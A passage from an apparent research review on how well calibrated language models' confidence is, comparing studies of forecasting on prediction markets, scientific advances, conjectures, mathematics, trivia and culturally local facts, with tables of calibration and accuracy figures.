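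If researchers match domains on accuracy by picking questions a model got right 65% of the time, luck will affect which ones they pick, so they should estimate difficulty from one set of attempts and measure overconfidence on another. They should also draw questions at random from each domain, since Juslin and colleagues found that selected questions produced twice as much overconfidence as random ones of equal difficulty. The questions must also have the same format and, as far as possible, the same visible signs of difficulty.

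The test would need a fair number of questions. With 65% accuracy and 1,000 independent questions in each domain, the difference in overconfidence has a standard error of about 2 points, so researchers could probably detect a true difference of 5 or 6 points. With 100 questions in each, the standard error is nearly 7 points, too large for them to detect a difference of that size.

If difficulty explains everything, the model should be equally overconfident in both domains, but if feedback has a separate effect, the model should be more overconfident about settlements. Feedback could still be useful even if overconfidence were equal, because it can make a model more accurate, and matching on accuracy removes that benefit from the comparison.

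Researchers could avoid much of this matching by training two copies of a model on the same questions and giving each copy different feedback, as in the medical experiment suggested earlier. But the copy with more complete grades might also become more accurate, so researchers would still have to compare the two on questions that were equally hard for both.

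## Forecasting: confidence where outcomes come late

A model can't look up or remember the answer to a question about the future. Forecasting questions also tend to have weak cues and late outcomes, so they are the best available test of the last three predictions: that confidence trained on checkable tasks is poorly calibrated when outcomes come late, that overconfidence grows as regularity falls, and that training on recorded outcomes removes the loss of calibration caused by delay. Most released models are overconfident about the future, though how much depends heavily on the kind of question. Training on resolved events greatly reduces this overconfidence. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months.

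Results also depend on whether researchers test a bare model, which answers from what it learned in training, or a forecasting system. A forecasting system adds news searches, several models or repeated attempts, and often a statistical correction to the final probability, so it can be well calibrated even if the model inside it isn't.

### Bare models on prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, supply thousands of questions with clear outcomes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models and two older Qwen models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the market Polymarket, with no other information. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 that someone would have scored by giving every event the overall rate.

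The paper splits Claude Opus's score into calibration error (0.012), resolution (0.034) and uncertainty (0.215). The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so Opus's probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points away from how often the events happened. Untrained people had almost the same calibration error, 0.0118, in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest on general knowledge. Opus's bigger weakness was its resolution, which was about a sixth of the maximum.

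On questions that resolved before 2025, whose outcomes Opus could have read about in training, its resolution was better (0.048) but its calibration error was worse (0.023). The uncertainty ranges for the two calibration errors overlap, so the difference may be chance, but one would expect the opposite difference if unknown outcomes caused miscalibration. The split between old and new questions doesn't fully separate known from unknown outcomes for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trained on text up to January 2026, by which time about 480 of the "new" questions had resolved.

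Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reported much worse calibration. His benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 questions from the US exchange Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude's Brier score, 0.227, was better than the 0.241 from always forecasting the overall rate, and with 300 questions the difference could be due to chance.

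These figures probably make four of the five models look worse than they were. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the probability of "yes" below 50% only once. It apparently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so the scoring treated "no, with 90% confidence" as a 90% chance of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times and gave a number below 50% only 42 times. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 show the same mismatch.

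If the numbers were the models' confidence in their answers, GPT-5.2 was 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time, so it was overconfident by 15 points. Its Brier score was then about 0.25, not the reported 0.433. On this reading, Claude was overconfident by 4.5 points and Qwen3 by 16. All five models were still overconfident, but Nel's conclusion that long reasoning damages calibration loses most of its support.

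Claude's numbers do match its answers, so its calibration curve is usable. The table combines the paper's ten bins into five.

| Probability Claude Opus 4.5 gave | Average in the group | Share that happened | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 10% | 19% | 68 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 34% | 73 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 34% | 70 |
| 60–80% | 69% | 64% | 53 |
| Over 80% | 91% | 69% | 36 |

The model's probabilities were too low at the low end and too high at the high end. The gap in the last group was 21 points, while chance would usually produce a gap of about 8 points in a group of 36 questions.

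Both papers give Brier scores by type of question, though not calibration.

| Question type | Four Claude models on Polymarket | Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.123–0.166 | 115 | 0.229 | 9 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.164–0.176 | 178 | 0.240 | 11 |
| Sports | 0.195–0.208 | 243 | 0.193 | 83 |
| Politics (Kalshi: elections) | 0.165–0.219 | 64 | 0.172 | 24 |
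| Geopolitics (Kalshi: world) | 0.102–0.229 | 34 | 0.262 | 6 |
| Entertainment | 0.036–0.160 | 14 | 0.187 | 47 |

These scores are not a reliable ranking of how well models understand each subject. If the weather questions mostly asked about rare extremes, a model could score well by giving every event a low probability. Scores for the smaller groups are also very noisy. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

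Claude's forecasts on a small group of Kalshi cryptocurrency questions show that a model can do badly without being overconfident. It got only 4 of 11 right, but its Brier score of 0.240 was slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, so it must have hedged. On another small group, 19 questions about whether somebody would mention a particular thing, it got 10 right and scored 0.357, about the same as if it had been 85% sure of every answer. Both subjects are hard to predict, but Claude's confidence seems to have reflected this only for cryptocurrency.

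### Football, the Oscars and a drawing game

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots from 2023 and 2024 with people on several tasks. Each week for ten weeks, about 50 people predicted American football games, and 106 people predicted nine Oscar winners the day before the ceremony. In a drawing game, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Everyone estimated how many answers they had got right. The table compares these estimates with the results.

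| Task | People | ChatGPT | Google's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | Expected 59%, got 61% | Expected 67%, got 66% | Expected 66%, got 57% |
| Oscars, out of 9 | Expected 4.3, got 3.7 | Expected 5.8, got 5.2 | Expected 6.1, got 6.1 |
| Drawings, out of 20 | Expected 12.9, got 12.4 | Expected 16.1, got 12.5 | Expected 14.4, got 0.9 |

The chatbots were better calibrated on future events than on drawings. ChatGPT's confidence in its football predictions differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points in an average week, compared with 15.7 for people. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by about 10 points in a week of 15 games by chance alone.

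But ChatGPT's confidence barely distinguished its correct football predictions from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.55, against 0.52 for people, and its weekly estimate stayed close to 67%. Its training data probably included enough about football to indicate roughly how often the better team wins. In this it resembles the stock-picker who can't pick winners but knows her success rate. The Oscars result is weaker evidence, since each chatbot predicted the same nine awards 15 times and a single upset could have affected the results of every run.

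In the drawing game, people expected to get 13.1 right beforehand and lowered this slightly after playing. ChatGPT raised its estimate from 13.2 to 16.1, and Google's chatbot went from 10.0 to 14.4 after getting almost everything wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which also covers the trivia part of the research, reports that only people adjusted their expectations afterwards. People may notice that they are struggling, but these chatbots apparently didn't, even though they had just produced the answers.

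### Ranges around a future number

Models look much more overconfident when they have to forecast a quantity. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search an archive of older articles, and for each question they gave a range meant to contain the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer most often, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, at 61.5%.

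The intelligence analysts Kelly and Mandel studied were also overconfident when they gave ranges but not when they answered true-or-false questions, so the format could explain much of the models' overconfidence here.

Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. Delay can't explain this gap, because large numbers don't take longer to become known than small ones. The questions cover eight subject areas, from sports to crime, but the paper doesn't break the results down by subject.

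The models gave wider ranges where their estimates were further off, but they didn't widen them enough. More reasoning helped some of them. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true answer 65% of the time at low effort and 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. These results are further reason to doubt that reasoning harms calibration in general.

### Whether, how and when a discovery will happen

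When forecasts are compared across subjects or formats, the events may differ too. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, avoided this problem by asking several questions about the same events. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. A model might be asked which of four mechanisms would make an advance possible, whether it would happen by a certain date, or in which month it would happen.

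One example is a study of opioid drugs in mice, published in December 2025. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong mechanism and predicted that the result wouldn't appear by the end of 2025. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029.

The table gives calibration on a sample of 500 advances, counting only those published after each model's training data ended. The models had no web search. The number in brackets is overconfidence in percentage points, with a minus sign for underconfidence.

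| Question | GPT-5.4, ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ECE | DeepSeek R1, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mechanism | 0.041 (−1) | 0.040 (−1) | 0.332 (+33) |
| Whether it will happen: real advances | 0.152 (+7) | 0.448 (+45) | 0.221 (+5) |
| Whether it will happen: altered versions | 0.211 (+21) | 0.193 (−12) | 0.564 (+14) |
| When it will happen | 0.339 (+34) | 0.251 (+25) | 0.278 (+28) |

GPT-5.4 and Claude were almost perfectly calibrated about how a discovery would be made but very overconfident about when. The outcomes were equally far away for both kinds of question, so delay can't explain the difference.

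Difficulty explains part of the pattern. GPT-5.4 got 82% of the mechanism questions right in this sample, but only 53% of the questions about whether an advance would happen. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast between Claude and DeepSeek on mechanisms. Claude was right about 72% of the time and DeepSeek about 57%, a difference of 15 points, but their overconfidence differed by 34 points.

The two middle rows need to be read together. In the full benchmark, about 43% of these questions describe a real advance, and the rest describe an altered version that the published paper doesn't support. Claude tended to answer "no", so it looks badly overconfident on the real advances and underconfident on the altered ones. Weighting the two rows by these shares gives overconfidence of about 15 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for Claude and 10 for DeepSeek.

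GPT-5.4's calibration hardly depended on whether it could have read about the result. Wu and colleagues report an ECE on mechanisms of 0.040 for advances published before its training data ended and 0.041 for later ones. On dates, the ECE was 0.321 and 0.339, respectively. When the model could search literature from before its cutoff, its ECE on dates for the later advances rose from 0.339 to 0.371.

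The errors on dates may look worse than they are. All six models tested on the full benchmark predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 4 to 26 months, but CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster in 2024 might correctly expect a third of a group of advances to arrive in 2025, a third in 2027 and a third in 2030, without knowing which would come first. A benchmark built in early 2026 would contain only the first third, so the forecaster would seem far too pessimistic. This is another case of selective feedback, because the later advances that would have shown the forecaster was right are missing. CUSP also gives partial credit that shrinks by about 10% with each month of error, so it is unclear what confidence in a date means.

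The outcomes were at least partly predictable, though. When people and GPT-4o used the same evidence to judge whether 100 advances in AI would happen, people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. The researchers told people to skip anything they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the results.

### Training on events that have resolved

None of the models above is known to have been rewarded for accurate forecasts during training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) at the company Lightning Rod Labs trained Qwen3-32B with such a reward. They used a language model to write 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles. For each question, Qwen saw only news from before the question's date and gave a probability. A separate model looked up what had happened later, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability Qwen had given to the actual outcome.

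Log loss is safe in forecasting, unlike in Damani and colleagues' experiment, because the question fixes the event and the model controls only the probability. If the event doesn't happen, the loss is 2.3 for a forecast of 90% and 0.9 for a forecast of 60%.

The researchers tested the model on 500 later questions of the same kind, and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

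| Model | Metaculus, Brier | Metaculus, ECE | Generated questions, Brier | Generated questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven attempts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training cut ECE by half on Metaculus and by two-thirds on the generated questions. Using a model seven times larger helped much less, and combining seven attempts made calibration slightly worse. Averaging removes random variation between attempts but not an error they all share.

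By a rough estimate, about half of the model's gain on Metaculus came from better calibration and the rest from better separating likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score fell by 0.068 in total. If every group of forecasts had been off by the average amount, the part of the score due to calibration error would have fallen from 0.218² to 0.104², or by about 0.037.

This gives the fifth prediction limited support. Once someone had turned the outcomes into a score, their late arrival was no obstacle. But the questions resolved within days or weeks, and the paper doesn't compare faster ones with slower ones. It also doesn't include a model trained to be calibrated on another subject, such as mathematics, so it can't rule out that such training would have worked nearly as well, as the general-skill view implies.

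For the same reason, none of these studies properly tests the third prediction. A proper test would require training a model's confidence only on questions like those in mathematics, then testing it on forecasts. Chandak and colleagues did the reverse, training on forecasts and testing on exam questions.

A model trained to forecast can still be badly calibrated. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained on Chandak and colleagues' open-ended questions. It was nearly calibrated when it stated probabilities below 50%, but overconfident above that. Its 75% forecasts were right 44% of the time, and its 93% forecasts were right 70% of the time, almost the same as Claude's record on Kalshi.

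Calibration also varied with the source of the questions. The model's ECE was 0.093 on questions like those in its training, 0.089 on sports questions and 0.178 on questions from the news outlet Al Jazeera. On the Al Jazeera questions, AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.587, so the model's confidence barely separated good forecasts from bad ones. Regularity might explain the difference, since sports have fixed rules and long records while an international news outlet covers more one-off events. The questions' difficulty or their distance from the training questions might also explain it.

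Sarfati and colleagues got better results by reading the model's internal activity. A probe trained on whether past forecasts had come true had an ECE of 0.044 on the usual questions and 0.140 on those from Al Jazeera. They repeated this with two larger models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models. Stated confidence had ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes. These models apparently already contained much of the information needed for calibrated forecasts, and about 12,000 graded attempts were enough to extract it.

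### Systems that search and combine forecasts

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

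Progress was fast. An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected parity in late 2026.

Metaculus found something similar in a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

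These results are for whole systems, so they are weaker evidence about the models inside them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme ranks bare models separately, giving each one the same prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that search and other additions put a system about nine months ahead of a bare model, but notes that the estimate was about nine months old.

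Some forecasters dispute the claim of parity. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that extrapolating from their old scores becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that some of the supposedly difficult questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with only a database. It also says nobody has checked whether the top systems mostly copy market prices, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done on an earlier version of the benchmark. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point about copying is good.

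In a forecasting forum post, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received. As of August 11, none of the 527 entrants had beaten those prices after he adjusted for the number of comparisons, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant that repeats market prices is as well calibrated as the market.

Even forecasters with truly equal accuracy can differ in calibration. On a set of questions with an uncertainty of 0.20, a forecaster with no calibration error and a resolution of 0.12 has a Brier score of 0.08. Another with a calibration error of 0.02 and a resolution of 0.14 has the same score, but its probabilities typically differ from the observed frequencies by about 14 percentage points. The institute's announcement reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the top systems are.

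Forecasting systems may well be calibrated, since developers can correct their probabilities at the end. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines search with statistical corrections for the biases of language models. The system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it did worse than the market, but averaging its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone. Such corrections depend on past forecasts with known outcomes, so the system still needs feedback even if the underlying model never receives any.

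### How much delay matters

This evidence doesn't fit well with the simple claim that slow feedback causes poor calibration. ChatGPT was calibrated on football and overconfident about drawings. GPT-5.4's calibration on the same discoveries ranged from excellent to poor depending on the question, and hardly changed between old results and new ones. Calibration improved quickly where researchers collected outcomes and trained models on them. Human forecasters in tournaments were likewise fairly well calibrated once they had clear questions and scores.

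The fourth prediction, that overconfidence grows as regularity falls, also fits the evidence poorly. ChatGPT could barely predict football results, yet it gave sensible probabilities. Knowing how often something happens seems to matter more than being able to predict each case. A model can learn those frequencies from years of published football results, but it has much less to go on for the date of a particular discovery.

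The tests above don't rule out a weaker claim, that delay matters when it leaves nobody with enough outcomes to score, because they mostly avoid that situation. KalshiBench's questions all closed within 46 days, and Metaculus's tournament covered less than five months. Although a month is a long time for a bridge player to wait for feedback, it is short for someone forecasting the effects of a treaty.

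### Conditional and long-range questions

Many of the forecasts people most want are conditional, such as whether unemployment will rise if a government raises a tax. These forecasts can be scored only if the condition happens. If each condition has a 10% chance, a researcher needs about 1,000 questions to collect 100 outcomes. It takes roughly that many outcomes to notice that forecasts made with 90% confidence come true only 80% of the time.

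Using forecasts to choose policies makes this worse. Suppose two policies each have a 50% chance of working, and a model's forecast for each is independently 10 points too high or too low, with equal probability. If the government picks the policy with the higher forecast, the average forecast for the chosen policy is 55%, so the model looks overconfident by 5 points on the policies that are tried. Its forecasts for the rejected policies are too low by the same amount on average, but nobody finds out because those policies are never tried, just as a manager never sees how rejected job applicants would have performed.

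Researchers can check some forecasts before the outcomes are known. Qin and Andriushchenko mention work that tests whether a model's answers to related questions are logically consistent. For example, the chance that a tax rises and unemployment follows should equal the chance of the tax rise multiplied by the chance of unemployment given the rise. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is calibrated, though, because consistent answers can still all be wrong.

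Long-range questions have a different problem, which undermines part of the fifth prediction. A program can easily score a ten-year forecast once the outcome is known, as that prediction assumed, but getting a real ten-year forecast from a model is hard. Suppose a researcher gives a question written in 2015 about the world in 2026 to a model whose training data ends in 2025. The model is making a one-year forecast, because its training data covers the ten years in between. Removing recent news from the prompt doesn't change that. Asking the model to forget those years doesn't work either, according to research that Li and colleagues cite.

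Turtel and colleagues dealt with this by using only events that resolved after the model's training data ended. That rule is sensible, but it limits the longest forecast anyone can train on to about the time since the cutoff. Developers retrain on recent text to keep models useful, and each retraining resets that limit to zero.

Long-range outcomes also provide less information than the same number of independent outcomes, because one war or recession can decide many of them at once. If the errors of 100 forecasts have an average correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 9 independent forecasts. Because of how one or two big events turned out, a model could be overconfident about a whole decade and appear well calibrated, or be well calibrated and appear overconfident.

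Skill at short-term forecasting might still carry over to longer questions. A model that has learned to start from base rates and avoid extreme probabilities would probably benefit from both habits. But other habits that work over a month can fail over a decade. If an arrangement has a 2% chance of ending each month, a forecast of "nothing will change" is right 98% of the time over one month but only about 9% over ten years. A model trained on short questions could learn to assign a 98% probability without learning the monthly rate behind it, and its training would never expose the error.

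Researchers could use existing models to start testing how calibration changes with forecast distance. Llama 3.3's training data ended in December 2023, so without web search it can forecast up to about two and a half years ahead on questions that have already resolved. Researchers could compare its calibration at one month, one year and two and a half years on questions of equal difficulty.

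## Mathematics, medicine, law and factual recall compared

Tests in mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge mostly use questions with known answers, but the subjects differ in how quickly and surely anyone can check a new answer. A program can check a sum almost at once, while a physician may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a court can change the right answer to a legal question. Quick and certain checking does not seem to be enough to calibrate a model. Models are often well calibrated on easy mathematics but can be badly overconfident on hard mathematics. When mathematics questions are as hard for them as questions in other subjects, they seem to be no better calibrated on the mathematics.

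### Conjectures that a model chose for itself

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model was to list only conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. It listed 100 and gave a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on all of them for about three weeks, and the proof checker Lean verified the solutions.

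The researchers excluded eight conjectures that had already been solved and five that were badly worded. On the other 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, so it should have resolved about 54. It resolved 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
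| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, although with only nine successes the standard error is about 0.10. In each of the first four groups, the forecasts were between 45 and 57 points too high. The model was therefore much better at ranking problems than at estimating its chance of solving them. Khaitan and colleagues found that it repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof. Its one 90% forecast failed this way because the simpler problem required inequalities that it couldn't prove.

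Some of the gap comes from letting the model choose the problems. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 conjectures and has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 promising ones and a 5% chance of solving each of the other 900. It misclassifies 50 of the promising ones as unpromising and 50 of the unpromising ones as promising. Its average forecast over all 1,000 is 10.5%, which matches the expected share solved. But if it lists only the 100 it classified as promising, it forecasts 60% for each and solves about 32.

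Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In this example, the success rate on the list falls to about 10% only if 90 of the 100 choices are mistakes. The model would then be listing 10% of the promising conjectures and 10% of the hopeless ones, so it couldn't tell them apart at all. The real model's AUROC suggests that it had some ability to do so. Nobody can measure the effect of selection directly, because the model kept no conjectures with forecasts below 50%. A fairer test would draw conjectures at random from a published list and ask the model for a forecast on each.

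Training on problems with answer keys may contribute to this overconfidence. People have already solved most of these problems, so the model learns how often a promising approach works on problems people can solve. It gets little practice on problems where every known approach fails. This would be another case of selective feedback, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Mathematics with answer keys

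Models can be much better calibrated on mathematics that has an answer key, but the key doesn't guarantee it. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to estimate their chance of solving each question before trying it. They then compared this confidence with the share of 100 attempts that succeeded. The table gives the typical gap (root-mean-square error) for two of the models. GSM8K is school mathematics, MATH is harder, and AIME is a competition for strong students.

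| Question set | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16 points | 21 points | 20 points |
| MATH | 14 points | 31 points | 29 points |
| AIME | 24 points | 64 points | 36 points |
| TriviaQA | 35 points | 50 points | 41 points |
| SimpleQA | 43 points | 68 points | 16 points |

Qwen's calibration error was three times as large on AIME as on GSM8K, though a program can grade both equally well. The correction in the last column used graded questions to replace each stated confidence with a more realistic one. It helped most on SimpleQA, probably because small models get nearly all of those questions wrong, so a low confidence is almost always accurate.

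These errors are mostly smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's on the conjectures, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of having an answer key, because the conjectures were also far harder and the models were different.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics and other subjects from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA. Its results allow a comparison at similar accuracy. The first row below compares subjects within MMLU-Pro. The second compares SuperGPQA's mathematics with MMLU-Pro's other subjects, using the seven models whose accuracy on the two differed by less than six points. Both rows leave out Qwen3's reasoning mode because the paper gives it exactly the same results as another model, presumably by mistake.

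| Comparison | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Other subjects, accuracy | Other subjects, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exam, nine models | 77% | 0.083 | 61% | 0.171 |
| Similar accuracy, seven models | 62% | 0.158 | 64% | 0.146 |

Mathematics looks twice as well calibrated as the other subjects within one exam, but it has no advantage when accuracy is similar. This supports the difficulty view and counts against the second prediction, that preference training harms calibration most where raters can't check the answers. The evidence is limited because the two exams chose their questions differently and the other subjects probably include sciences whose answers are also easy to check.

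### Recall and multi-step reasoning

A program can grade a trivia answer as easily as a calculation, so if calibration depended only on how easily answers can be graded, it should be similar on both. Studies have reached different conclusions about which has worse calibration, partly because they measure different kinds of confidence.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) studied 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. When the models chose among lettered options, the ECE of their token probabilities was substantially higher on multi-step reasoning tasks than on factual recall. But much of this difference may just reflect harder questions, because many of the released models put nearly all their probability on one letter every time.

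Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral tended to commit to one option early, and their token probabilities clustered near certainty. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned, and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

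Answer consistency stayed well calibrated even when answers ran to thousands of tokens, but the test may have favoured it. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately, so most correct judgments were rejections of wrong options. Rejecting an implausible option is often easier than finding the right answer.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities after answering questions from 38 tasks. The ratings predicted failure better on retrieval and recognition tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for difficulty, although they used only two levels, standard and hard. Effort ratings were usually the best predictor of failure on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability ratings were more often the best predictors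 on retrieval tasks.

Failure was also easier to predict on tasks with one correct answer than on tasks that call for subjective judgment. This fits the feedback view, since subjective tasks offer less clear feedback. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how well the ratings ranked answers, so a model could do well on this test and still be overconfident.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on trivia, mathematics questions from an online forum, and logic puzzles. The results show how far ranking and calibration can diverge. The table shows the confidence the models stated after answering.

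| Subject | GPT-5.4, ECE | GPT-5.4, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.194 | 0.606 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics | 0.315 | 0.751 | 0.108 | 0.791 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.286 | 0.690 | 0.472 | 0.695 |

Both models separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics than in trivia, but their ECE was higher in mathematics. The puzzles have exact answers too, and Claude's ECE on them was about six times its ECE on trivia.

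After attempting the problems, Claude was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics, but its calibration was worse in logic. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791 on the mathematics questions, and its ECE worsened from 0.341 to 0.472 on the logic puzzles. A wrong calculation may leave visible signs, while a faulty chain of deductions can look complete, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's unfinished proofs seem to have done.

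Reasoning can also improve calibration on questions that need little of it. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models without reasoning in 33 of 36 comparisons, including on trivia, where the two kinds were usually about equally accurate. To find out why, they removed parts of one model's written reasoning. Removing the alternatives and changes of direction raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, while its accuracy stayed at 73%. Removing the statements about the model's confidence raised ECE only to 0.063.

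One model had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA when it stated its confidence by choosing from ten labelled ranges, such as "highly likely" for 80–90%, and 0.184 when it wrote a number. This difference is larger than many of the differences between subjects, so ECEs from studies that asked for confidence in different ways are not comparable.

### Four kinds of question in one test

*ConfidenceBench* avoids this problem by asking for confidence in the same way on every question. Its creators, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions of each of four kinds and gave them to 15 models:

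- **Mathematics:** calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated.
- **Spatial reasoning:** for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. The weakest model was severely overconfident.
- **Word lookup:** for example, the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book. The weakest model was severely overconfident here too.
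- **Unknowable facts:** for example, the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models tended to say 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, but were right more often than that.

Feedback alone can't easily explain the results for unknowable facts. A model can't have learned from graded answers about that kiosk, yet the models recognised that they were guessing, which is obvious from the question itself. The general-skill view would predict this. The models may have scored above chance because whoever wrote the options made the right one slightly more plausible.

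Word lookup is the opposite case. It has an exact answer, and the book's text may well have been in the training data, but the question gives little indication of whether the model can recall that particular word.

Calibration differed widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an overall ECE of 0.344, compared with 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. There were only 50 questions of each kind, so small differences between the categories could be noise.

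These results show why a model can be poorly calibrated in a subject even when its answers are checkable. A developer can grade millions of mathematics answers without scoring the model's confidence in them. Even a model that has learned its success rate on ordinary problems may not lower its confidence on an unusually hard one.

### Facts that few people write about

The first prediction was that calibration depends on how much relevant text a model was trained on. Short factual questions from different cultures offer a rough test, because the answers are equally definite but much less has been written about some cultures.

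*MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of such questions, found severe overconfidence. When they stated more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. ECE was 0.341 for GPT-5.2, 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next.

Kale tried to separate the effect of language from that of knowledge by testing models in Marathi, an Indian language. The models' calibration changed little when the trivia, mathematics and logic questions were translated into Marathi. It was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers had written about local events, using Marathi news. Calibration therefore seems to depend more on what was in the models' training data than on the language of the question.

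This fits the first prediction, but that prediction was about base models. These were released models, and their later training may have changed their confidence. Local questions are also likely to be harder for these models. A better test would compare local and widely known facts that a model gets right equally often.

### Medical exams

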